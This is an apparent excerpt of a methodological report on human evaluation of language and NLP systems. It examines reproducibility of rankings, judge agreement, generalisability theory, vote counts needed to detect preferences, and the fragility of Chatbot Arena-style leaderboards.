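| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 | 100 | 2 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of cross-language summaries | 4 | 60 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 3 | 120 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Clarity of texts written from data | 6 | 24 | 60 | 12 of 15 |
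| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 10 | 4 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of text continuations | 5 | 192 | 90 to 96 | 2 of 4; 2 of 4 |
| Overall quality of long-document summaries | 2 | about 32 | 4 | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 |
| Meaning kept in restyled sentences | 6 | 50 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 3 | at least 100 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

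Ten of the 19 repeats preserved the entire ranking of systems. Across all 19, 97 of 130 pairs of systems (75%) kept their order, whereas random rankings would preserve about half on average. The reports don't give kappas for these experiments, so we can't check whether low agreement predicted changes in the rankings.

The experiment on text continuations is the most like a typical preference study. Crowdworkers compared a language-model method called DExperts with four alternatives and chose the more fluent output or a tie. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser write in *ReproHum #0927-03* that they could not reproduce the original results. The table also suggests this, with only two of four findings upheld, but it counts "tie" as a possible winner. Ties made up 33% to 40% of the original answers but only 19% to 23% of those Dinkar and colleagues collected.

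People's preferences between systems look more stable than how often they chose "tie". DExperts got more votes than two of the other systems in the original evaluation and in both repeats. It was level with a third in the original, at 30% each, and one or two points ahead in the repeats. Only the comparison with the fourth changed direction. DExperts trailed by 26% to 35% in the original and by 30% to 41% in one repeat, but led by 42% to 40% in the other.

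Other reversals are harder to dismiss. In the experiment on restyled sentences, one system scored highest in the original evaluation (90 out of 100) and lowest in the repeat (46), which reversed all five of its comparisons with the other systems. Six of the other ten comparisons kept their order, including all four that involved the weakest of the remaining systems.

### Repeats that fail for other reasons

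Some contradictions between repeated evaluations probably come from errors in handling the data. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, studied three papers for which one repeat confirmed the original results and another contradicted them. They had groups of language models answer the same questions, and the models' scores generally agreed with the original and the repeat that confirmed it.

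For the meeting summaries, the scores in the contradictory repeat barely correlated with any of the others. An unusual group of judges probably wouldn't cause this, so Huidrom and Belz suspect that the link between scores and summaries was lost. In a repeat about basketball reports, most correlations were clearly negative, which suggests that someone reversed the sign of the scores. Both explanations are inferences from the correlations. The language models' scores are also not a neutral check, because they may be biased toward the preferences of the human majority.

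*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes a possible mix-up of labels in a preference study of synthetic speech. The original paper tested a new training method with two speech programs, Tacotron and FastSpeech. Listeners preferred the new method by 52% to 11% with Tacotron but slightly preferred the old method with FastSpeech. In both repeat studies, the new method had a large lead with FastSpeech and little or none with Tacotron. One team found that its results matched the original much better if it swapped the programs' names.

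In another study from the same round, the ranking of the systems depended on which judge's scores were used. Three people had rated the first ten dialogue summaries, and the original researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one. They didn't explain how they measured experience, so the teams repeating the study tried each judge's scores in turn.

### Recent studies of language models

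Recent studies of language models usually check whether rankings are stable by leaving out some of the judges, which is cheaper than recruiting new ones but a weaker test. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on AI-generated research ideas. Two judges gave the same answer about overall quality 56.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60 with ties counted as half a vote for each side, so most disagreements were probably between a tie and a preference. Leaderboards built from a random half of the judges had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full leaderboard.

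That figure somewhat overstates the ranking's stability, because the full leaderboard includes the votes of the remaining half. If the judges' errors are independent, it implies a correlation of roughly 0.96 between two separate panels of the original size. The ranking would still be very stable, at least for judges from the same population looking at the same ideas.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports lower agreement, with an alpha of 0.238 for choosing the better of two research proposals. Leaving out any one judge did not change the order of the four models, so no single judge determined the ranking. A new panel could still have produced a different ranking.

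Two other studies changed the number or type of judges, not only the selection of votes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared single ratings of translations with the average of three judges' ratings. The averages varied less and put the systems in a slightly different order. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), people and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol graded models' answers to questions about language and literature. Their rankings of the models had a concordance of 0.994, which for two rankings equals a correlation of about 0.99. Another automated judge, Qwen, had a concordance of 0.909 with the human ranking, or a correlation of about 0.82, and ranked some models substantially higher or lower than people did. Because the judges graded answers rather than stating preferences, their personal taste probably had less influence.

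### Gaps, items and judges

A ranking is more likely to repeat when the gaps between systems are large. Six pairs of systems did not keep their order across two repeated evaluations, the more successful repeat of the meeting summaries and the repeat on texts written from data. All six pairs had been less than 0.3 points apart in the original studies, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 7. All 16 pairs with larger gaps kept their order.

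Belz and colleagues report that repeated scores tended to be closer to the originals when there were more judges. With seven or more, the average variation between original and repeated scores was below 23% in 13 of 14 cases. This is weaker evidence about rankings, because scores can change a lot without affecting the order of the systems. When new judges rated the questions about children's stories, every system's score fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points out of 5, but the ranking stayed the same.

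Experiments in the table with at least seven judges preserved the order of 87% of system pairs, compared with 66% for those with fewer judges. Experiments with at least 100 items per system preserved 86%, compared with 69% for those with fewer items. But the two paraphrase experiments had both many judges and many items, and all four of their repeats preserved the order of every pair. Without those two experiments, the figures are 76% with at least seven judges and 66% with fewer, and 70% with at least 100 items per system and 69% with fewer.

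The paraphrase experiments show that a large, simple study can consistently rank systems with similar win rates. Crowdworkers only had to choose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. In the 2021 paper, the two systems with the closest win rates won about 47% and 44% of their comparisons, and both repeats put them in the same order.

Larger gaps and more votes make a ranking less likely to be due to chance, but judges who apply a different standard can still change it. In the original study of errors in scientific definitions, both judges found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's, a gap of 51 points. In the repeat, two new judges found errors in 57% of the first system's definitions and 54% of the second's. There were plenty of definitions, but each study had only two judges.

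## An audit in which the ranking did not hold

A ranking can depend on who the judges were even if the study is large and no data are missing. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports this result from an audit of its own leaderboard. Eight language models were asked to express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated the results for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Every judge rated every system on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Gemma-3-27B came first with an average of 3.67, and Grok-4-Fast came last with 3.33.

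The judges hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.039). Sadab and Sakhawat had originally reported correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between the judges, which they called "low but positive agreement". Alpha is lower because it also counts differences in leniency, and the judges' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. But leniency doesn't distort this ranking, since a generous judge raises the scores of all eight systems. The ranking depends on whether the judges favoured the same systems.

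### Two tests of the same eight averages

The eight systems' averages have a standard deviation of 0.117 points. To test whether the systems differ, we divide this by the standard deviation we would expect by chance if they were all equally good, then square the result to get F. F should be near 1 if the systems are equally good and well above 1 if they differ. Its value depends on what we count as chance.

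| What counts as chance | Expected spread if the systems are equal | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual noise | 0.027 points | 18.62 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Residual noise and judges' leanings | 0.153 points | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Residual noise is the variation in ratings that remains after we account for the sentence, the system, the judge and each pairing of these. Each system's average covers 870 ratings, so this noise almost cancels out. Measured against this noise, the systems clearly differ.

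The second test adds the system-by-judge interaction, which is the judges' consistent leanings towards particular systems. These leanings had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. Averaging over sentences doesn't remove them, and there were only three judges to average over. If the eight systems were equally good, leanings of this size would spread their scores more widely than the scores in the audit.

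The first test checks whether the same three people would produce a similar ranking with new sentences, and they almost certainly would. The second checks whether three other people would, and there is no evidence for that. In statistical terms, the first test treats judges as fixed and the second treats them as random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats raters as random when they represent a larger group and the conclusions should apply to that group. The first test would have been the right one if Sadab and Sakhawat had only wanted to please these three people.

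With the usual paired test over sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly, or 13 after a correction for multiple tests. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated each judge as a single observation, none of the differences were significant. All three judges favoured the same system in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 we would expect if their preferences were unrelated.

Significant results of this sort can easily arise by chance. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used real ratings of summaries to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good. When three judges rated all 100 documents, ordinary tests at the 5% level found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulations.

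### How many judges would have been enough?

Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends this reasoning to the design of a study. It splits the variation in ratings into components and uses them to predict how reliable a different design would be. For R judges and N items, the reliability of a system's average is

G = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)/R + V(system × item)/N + V(residual)/(N · R)]

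V(system) is the variance of the systems' true averages, and the other three terms are error. The formula omits judges' leniency and sentence difficulty because they affect all systems alike. More items reduce the last two terms but not V(system × judge)/R, so adding items raises reliability only up to a limit. With unlimited items, the formula becomes the Spearman–Brown formula for panels, applied to systems instead of items.

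Sadab and Sakhawat put the reliability of their study at 0.336. They calculate that with the same 290 sentences, they would need 27 judges to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold, and 70 to reach 0.9. By their figures, even an infinite number of sentences would raise reliability to only about 0.35 with three judges.

The general point is sound, but 0.336 is probably too high. The published averages give both 0.336 and the figure of 27 judges if we treat the whole spread between the eight systems as real. Some of that spread must come from the judges' leanings. The standard method subtracts the variance expected by chance, which here gives 0.0136 − 0.0233 = −0.0097. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, notes that such estimates can be negative when the true value is close to zero. The usual practice is to report zero, which would make the reliability zero too, and adding any number of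 judges would not raise it.

The data are inconclusive, because an interval for the reliability based on the second F test runs from 0 to about 0.63. At the upper end, about eight judges would be enough to reach 0.8. The estimate of 27 judges is therefore only a rough guide, and planning a new study would require a larger pilot.

Other tasks may need far fewer judges. Anand analysed SummEval, a public data set in which three experts rated summaries by 16 systems. The system-by-judge variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems. In the emoji study it was nearly six times as large, even if we count the whole spread between systems as real. At a ratio of 0.34, two experts would reach 0.8 if they rated enough articles.

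### Leaving out one judge

A simpler check is to remove each judge in turn and recalculate the ranking.

| Judges | Winner | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma-3-27B | 3 | |
| Without the first | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 | 0.55 |
| Without the second | Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 0.90 |
| Without the third | Mistral-Large | 8 | 0.62 |

According to the audit's abstract, removing any judge changes the winner, but it did so in only two of the three cases. Still, Claude-3-Haiku could come first or last depending on which judges were on the panel. Kendall's tau between pairs of judges' rankings was −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07, so the judges essentially did not agree.

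Leaving out one judge at a time can expose a fragile ranking, but passing this check is weak evidence that a ranking is stable. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason before answering and one by a model without that training. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes. Removing any one judge changed the win rate by at most 4.1 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that no individual drove the results.

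But removing one of seven judges moves the average by only a sixth of that judge's distance from it, so a shift of 4.1 points means the removed judge was about 25 points from the average. One judge preferred the reasoning models 80% of the time, and another only 36.7%. Those two judges alone imply a standard error of at least 4.8 points for the win rate, so a new panel could easily prefer the other models.

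### More emojis, higher ratings

Sadab and Sakhawat also looked for what explained the ratings. The average number of emojis explained 78.7% of the variance between systems. Gemma used 4.95 emojis per sentence and Grok used 2.58. In individual ratings, each additional emoji was associated with a score 0.16 points higher, and the gap between first and last place was only 0.34 points.

Most of this link seems to come from one judge, whose ratings rose by 0.33 points per emoji, compared with 0.09 and −0.02 for the other two. If that judge's slope also holds between systems, it accounts for about 0.26 of the 0.34-point gap between Gemma and Grok.

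To remove the effect of length, Sadab and Sakhawat compared two systems only on sentences where both used the same number of emojis. This left 2,599 comparisons, about a third of those possible.

| System | Rank by average rating | Emojis per sentence | Win rate at equal length | Rank at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4.95 | 54.3% | 2 |
| Mistral-Large | 2 | 4.87 | 50.6% | 5 |
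| Claude-3-Haiku | 3 | 4.92 | 49.9% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4 | 4.55 | 42.8% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 3.45 | 54.1% | 3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6 | 2.67 | 60.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7 | 3.88 | 42.2% | 8 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 8 | 2.58 | 51.7% | 4 |

Their claim that this reverses the leaderboard is too strong. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.12, so they are nearly unrelated rather than opposite, and Gemma only drops from first to second.

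The new ranking doesn't show that Gemini would beat Gemma. Systems that use about five emojis will mostly match each other, as will those that use two or three, so Gemini's 60.3% win rate probably comes largely from comparisons with Grok, and Gemma's 54.3% from comparisons with Mistral and Claude. The new ranking also relies on the same three judges.

Length may not have been a bias at all. The instructions allowed up to five emojis, and a fourth or fifth might have captured the emotion better. Sadab and Sakhawat's best evidence against this is a second measure, for which they trained a simple program to guess a sentence's labelled emotion from the emojis alone. Gemini and Grok, which used the fewest emojis, scored as well as Gemma. But the measure rewards consistency, and as Sadab and Sakhawat point out, a system that always used a culturally inappropriate emoji for sadness would do well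 on it.

Length matters much less in some other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. In *SAGA* (2026), Icelandic speakers compared text from a specially trained model with text from its base model. Excluding ties, they preferred the trained model in 78% of judgments when its text was longer and in 77% when it wasn't, although the second figure comes from only 19 pairs.

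Researchers can also control length before collecting ratings. When Anand had language models judge answers to public test prompts, longer answers tended to get higher scores, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25. On prompts that set explicit limits on format and length, the correlation was −0.004. Asking every system for exactly three emojis would have made the matched comparison unnecessary.

### What three judges cannot show

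With three judges, the stricter test can only detect very large differences, so a p-value of 0.76 doesn't mean that the eight systems are equally good. If the true averages differed as much as the observed ones, the test would give a significant result only about one time in six. With judges as the unit, the averages of a typical pair of systems would have to be about 0.9 points apart to differ significantly, which is almost three times the gap between first and last place. The audit shows that the leaderboard lacked support, but some of its order may still be right.

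The estimate of the judges' leanings is also uncertain because it comes from three people. Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge this and add that all three were university-educated and of similar age. A more varied panel might have had even larger leanings. The analysis treats the judges as a random sample, but they weren't one, so the result applies at most to people like them.

Using paired choices instead of ratings would have removed leniency and probably raised alpha, but it would not have improved the ranking, because leniency had already cancelled out. Ratings can also exaggerate the leanings of judges who use more of the scale than others. That can't explain why the judges put the systems in such different orders, since stretching or compressing a scale doesn't change the order.

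Paired choices might still reduce the leanings themselves, and Anand found some evidence of this for automated judges. With unlimited items, a single judge giving ratings from 0 to 5 could reach a reliability of 0.60 to 0.93, depending on the prompts and the judges, compared with 0.986 for paired choices. However, the two experiments used different sets of systems and judges, and people may not behave like language models.

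### Preference studies that treat judges as a sample

The story comparison is closer to a typical preference study, and its kappa was 0.068. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o, an older model without the reasoning training, with 60.0% of the votes at one setting and 62.9% at another. When the researchers redrew the story pairs at random but kept the same seven judges, GPT-5 stayed ahead in at least 99.9% of the samples. When they also modelled the judges as a sample, the 95% intervals for GPT-5's share of the votes were 43% to 78% and 46% to 81%. Both intervals include 50%, so its lead was no longer significant.

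Some of the study's other results held up. The judges also chose which story provoked more emotion, and GPT-5 won 70.7% of those votes at the first setting, with an interval from 58% to 83%, but alpha for that question was −0.006 over all the story pairs when the researchers coded votes by type of model. The stricter analysis can therefore detect a real preference even when agreement is no better than chance. Five of the 18 intervals in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* excluded 50%, and we would expect about one to do so by chance if there were no real preferences.

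More judges make such results easier to establish. Steen and Markert had 60 people rate the coherence of summaries by four systems and of the human-written reference summaries. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.22. But when they repeatedly split the data into two halves with no judges or documents in common, the five sources' average scores in one half had a mean correlation of 0.96 with those in the other. The emoji study had lower agreement, but it also had only three judges.

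The statistical model has to allow judges to favour different systems. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) treated raters as random but let them differ only in leniency. It found almost no variation between them and concluded that they were highly consistent. Three judges could be equally strict and still rank the systems in three different orders, and this model would count their disagreement as noise. Steen and Markert's model let judges differ both in leniency and in which systems they favoured.

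Ignoring the judges' identities can make a result look stronger than it is, even with a large panel. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two models using safety ratings from 123 people who all rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout, as real studies usually do.

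Researchers can make this calculation before they recruit anyone. In a pilot for *Roleplay-doh* (2024), a study of AI-simulated patients, judges often disagreed. The researchers then simulated the full study, treating judges as a random sample, and found that five were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expected. The number needed depends on the size of the effect and of the judges' leanings, so five isn't a rule for other studies.

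## Vote data and simulations: how many judgments, items and judges

The number of votes a study needs depends mostly on how close the two systems are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for this number and applies it to several large collections of human votes. The number the rule gives is a lower limit, because the rule assumes votes are independent, and two votes by the same person usually aren't.

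### A rule for independent votes

Suppose we want a 90% chance of detecting a preference with a test at the 5% level. The test counts a win rate as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Since the measured win rate will often fall short of the true one, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors away to pass the test 90% of the time, or 3.24 in all. With n independent votes and fairly close systems, the standard error is about 0.5/√n. Setting the preference margin equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

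n ≈ 2.63 / margin²

| True win rate | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Lee uses the 56% case to explain why so many evaluations are inconclusive. With 500 votes, a study would miss this preference about one time in four, so a non-significant result would be poor evidence that the systems are equally good.

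A pilot study of 30 to 100 votes, which Lee suggests for finding the margin in advance, is too small. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a margin of 6 points with a standard error of 7. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%, which includes both no preference (50%) and a preference large enough to need only 66 votes. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that would matter in practice and plan for that.

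### How close are real systems?

Lee's main data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Only 34 pairs of models had at least 200 votes, not counting ties. Six of them, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee says in the introduction that these pairs need at least 500 votes, but that figure is for their median margin, 0.072. For a margin of 0.10, the rule gives 263 votes.

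Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin was 0.32, meaning one model won 82% of the votes. But people who use a leaderboard usually want to choose between the best few models, where margins are likely to be small. Six out of 34 is also a rough estimate, which could easily have been half as high or nearly twice as high.

The share of close comparisons was 14.2% for AI-generated images and 41% for computer code, even though the code judges could run the programs. These figures are even rougher because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten votes. Ten votes give a standard error of 16 points, so many comparisons may be on the wrong side of the 0.10 cutoff. The image figure also describes two models on a single prompt, rather than overall.

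Lee argues that carefully chosen prompts produce larger margins than the prompts visitors type. Lee cites a comparison with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart, but the published margins don't support the claim.

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Margin at the 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.187 |
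| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Pairs with margins up to 0.10 | 17.6% | 20.0% |

MT-Bench does do better in another of Lee's tests. In samples of 100 votes per pair, the typical win rate was 9.3 standard errors from 50% on MT-Bench and 6.1 in the Arena. However, judging by the number of samples, this test seems to have used about 100 Arena pairs instead of 34, so the gap may be due to differences in the models compared.

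Lee also reports that, for pairs of models found in both data sets, win rates varied 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena as in MT-Bench. Nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair, so its win rate is either 0 or 1, and the variance of these win rates is 0.25 minus the squared margin. The margin therefore determines the variance, and a lower variance can't explain a larger margin. MT-Bench has several votes on many prompts, so some of its variation counts as noise within prompts. Adding that back reduces the ratio to about 1.3. Good prompts may well help, but these data are weak evidence that they do.

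### Moving votes between prompts

If people have clear preferences on only some types of prompt, collecting votes on the rest seems wasteful. Lee examines a two-stage procedure in which researchers collect a few votes on every type of prompt, then spend the rest of the budget on the 10% to 30% of types with the clearest preferences.

This works in simulations where a few types hold most of the signal. When the signal is spread thinly, no type is much more informative than the others, so the first stage uses up votes without finding types worth concentrating on. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no allocation improves on natural shares by more than a constant factor, because all of the preference could lie in a type that gets less than its natural share of votes.

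When Lee replayed the procedure on real votes, it didn't help in the Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a preference from 6.7% to 8.1%. A test at the 5% level would give a positive result 5% of the time by chance alone.

The theorems are about whether people have detectable preferences on the prompts, not which system wins overall. They measure the evidence by the average squared margin per prompt, which is a quarter of the "left or right" kappa. Squaring removes the sign, so preferences for A and for B add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example, where 66% of people prefer A on half of the prompts and 66% prefer B on the other half, the average squared margin is about 0.025 even though the systems are tied.

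Even those preferences may be undetectable in practice. The test in Lee's proof requires the researcher to know the margin on every prompt in advance. Without that knowledge, and with only one vote per prompt, the votes in this example would look exactly like coin flips. Telling them apart requires repeated votes on the same prompts.

Concentrating on the clearest prompts can also reverse the result. Suppose there are ten equally common types of prompt. System A wins 55% of the votes on nine of them, and system B wins 75% on the tenth. A wins 52% of the votes overall. A procedure that keeps only the clearest type would collect its remaining votes on the tenth and rank B above A.

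For an overall win rate, prompt types can keep their natural shares, because moving votes between them gains little precision. Votes are almost equally noisy on every type of prompt. The standard deviation of a single vote is 0.50 when people are evenly split and still 0.40 when 80% of them agree.

### Ties and repeat voters

Lee drops ties, so the rule counts only decisive votes. In the Arena, the median share of ties was 11.4% for all well-sampled pairs and 21.1% for those with margins up to 0.10. At the higher rate, researchers would need about 930 votes to get 731 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same total, because it shrinks the margin but also makes the votes less variable. In the appendix, Lee accounts only for the smaller margin and so overstates how many extra votes researchers need if they keep ties.

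The assumption that votes are independent is a bigger problem. Lee tested it by grouping votes by prompt, and the standard errors hardly changed. But more than 99.9% of Arena prompts appear only once for a given pair of models, so nearly every group contained a single vote. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for AI agents, explains that this kind of grouping reproduces the ordinary standard errors. The dependence is more likely to come from people who vote repeatedly, which Lee's check could not detect. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), one person may have voted many times, but the Arena data do not identify voters.

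Lee calculates that, for a margin of 0.05, a correlation of 0.0001 between all the votes raises the number of votes needed from 1,051 to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough.

Judges' personal leanings have the same effect. Suppose the true win rate is 56% and, as in an earlier example, the judges' own win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the judges cast equal numbers of votes and every vote is on a new prompt, a 90% chance of detection requires roughly this many votes:

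| Judges | Votes needed | Votes per judge |
|---|---|---|
| As many as votes | 730 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 | 1,400 | 23 |
| 40 | 2,600 | 65 |
| 30 | over 25,000 | over 800 |
| 29 or fewer | no number is enough | |

The estimates for overall preference in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, which come from only seven people, correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 to 18 points, so 10 points is not a pessimistic assumption. Lee's rule is therefore reasonable for a website with thousands of occasional voters, but it can be far too optimistic for a study with a small panel.

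### More items or more judges per item?

Researchers with a fixed budget also have to decide how many people should judge each item. Riley and colleagues found that one rating per translation gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Other researchers recommend ten or more people per item, and sometimes as many as 100.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic people will find a comment. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and simulated three sets of answers: one representing people, one from a model that matched people perfectly, and one from a slightly distorted copy of that model. They asked how many items and answers per item it takes to show that the undistorted model is better.

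For some measures, the best use of a fixed budget was to collect up to 100 answers per item. One was mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's average answer and the human average. With this measure, detecting the difference between the models took at least 25 answers per item, even with 1,000 items. But when Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items were better than more answers per item.

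Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to categorical answers in *Forest vs Tree*, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 answers. On every data set, 1,000 answers or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and base their advice on the goal. More items are generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority answer, and more judges per item are better for testing whether it captures the full range of opinion.

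#### Why the target matters

Suppose 70% of people would call a certain comment toxic. If we ask five people, the share who say so will typically be off by 20 points, enough to hide a small difference between two models. If we ask 100, it will be off by about 5. Adding items helps less than adding people, because mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error before averaging, so an overestimate on one comment can't cancel an underestimate on another. With N items and K answers per item, the evidence for a small difference grows roughly with √N × K, so for a fixed budget it is better to collect more answers per item.

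In a win rate, the errors do cancel. A surprising vote for A on one prompt offsets a surprising vote for B on another, and we never need to know what most people think about either prompt. With 1,500 votes, an "A or B" kappa of 0.1 and no personal leans, the formula from earlier in the report gives these standard errors for nearly tied systems:

| Judges per item | Items | Standard error of the win rate |
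|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 500 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 150 | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 30 | 3.1 points |

Three judges per item cost little precision compared with one, while 50 more than double the standard error. Three can even be the best choice if items are expensive, for example because experts have to write the prompts. If preparing an item costs c times as much as a vote, the most precise win rate for the money comes from about

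K = √[c · (1 − κ)/κ]

judges per item. At a kappa of 0.1, this is 3 if an item costs as much as a vote and 6 if it costs four times as much. If items are practically free, one judge per item is best.

The simulations also understate how much items matter in real comparisons. The distorted model is further from human opinion on every item, so a few items can reveal the difference. Real systems usually have different strengths. One may be better at poems and the other at recipes, and a study with ten prompts could easily include too many of either. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not try to reproduce the complexity of real models.

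#### Keeping track of who answered

The simulations above treat every answer as if it came from a new person. Pandita and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption. They used DICES, a data set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, to compare simulations that drew new judges for each conversation with ones that kept the same judges throughout.

Ignoring the judges' identities made the p-values too small. The earlier figures of 0.019 and 0.045 were for accuracy with 5,000 ratings. For mean absolute error with 1,000 ratings, tracking identities raised the p-value from 0.020 to 0.032 and the best number of judges per conversation from 40 to 100. The p-values for both measures stayed below 0.05 because the models were quite different, with 30% of one model's answers altered at random. When 20% were altered, tracking identities raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result.

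| Measure | New judges for each conversation | Same judges throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Conversations on which each model was closer to people | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy against the majority answer | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

These results support having more judges in a study, but not necessarily more judges per item. When the same people rate everything, the number of judges in the study equals the number per item, so the simulation can't show which one helps. A hundred judges could cover 1,000 prompts if each rated a different ten. Likewise, the 27 judges recommended in the emoji audit need not all rate every sentence.

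Having many judges per item is not always best in the simulations. For a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, one rating per comment was best for accuracy and several related measures, whether or not Pandita and colleagues took account of which judges worked together.

A study that only needs to rank systems should therefore spend most of its budget on new items and divide them among many judges. But with one vote per item, researchers can't calculate kappa or check whether a judge's unusual votes reflect unusual prompts. They can solve this by having two or more judges vote on each item in a random subset.

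### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

Public leaderboards have far more votes than most studies, but a few votes can still decide who comes first. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score, θ, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

The scores that best fit all the votes determine the ranking. This makes it possible to rank two systems that judges have rarely or never compared directly, but votes about other systems also affect their order.

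Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model. In a Chatbot Arena data set with 57,477 votes, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets are especially influential because the ranking model gives them a very low probability.

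| Data set | Votes | Removals that change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena (answers from web searches) | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 |

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, but it gives little information about the rest of the ranking.

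A small percentage of votes can also overturn a lead that is statistically significant. If two systems meet n times, the number of votes by which one leads has a standard error of about √n, so a lead is significant if it exceeds roughly 2√n. This threshold is 200 votes out of 10,000, or 2%, but only 2,000 out of a million, or 0.2%. Removing slightly more than that many of the leader's votes would reverse the order. The share of removable votes therefore isn't a substitute for a confidence interval, and large leaderboards tend to look more fragile by this measure.

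Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. Both may have helped, but the models being compared also differed. MT-Bench had six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from rival companies. The Arena's top two were versions of the same model, which people probably found hard to tell apart.

The number of models compared also affects whether a change of judges alters their ranking. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), switching to a different group of judges reversed the verdict on 29.8% of items, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. The same amount of disagreement would have changed a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. More models usually mean smaller gaps between adjacent models, so a stable ranking of six is weak evidence that a longer ranking would be stable.

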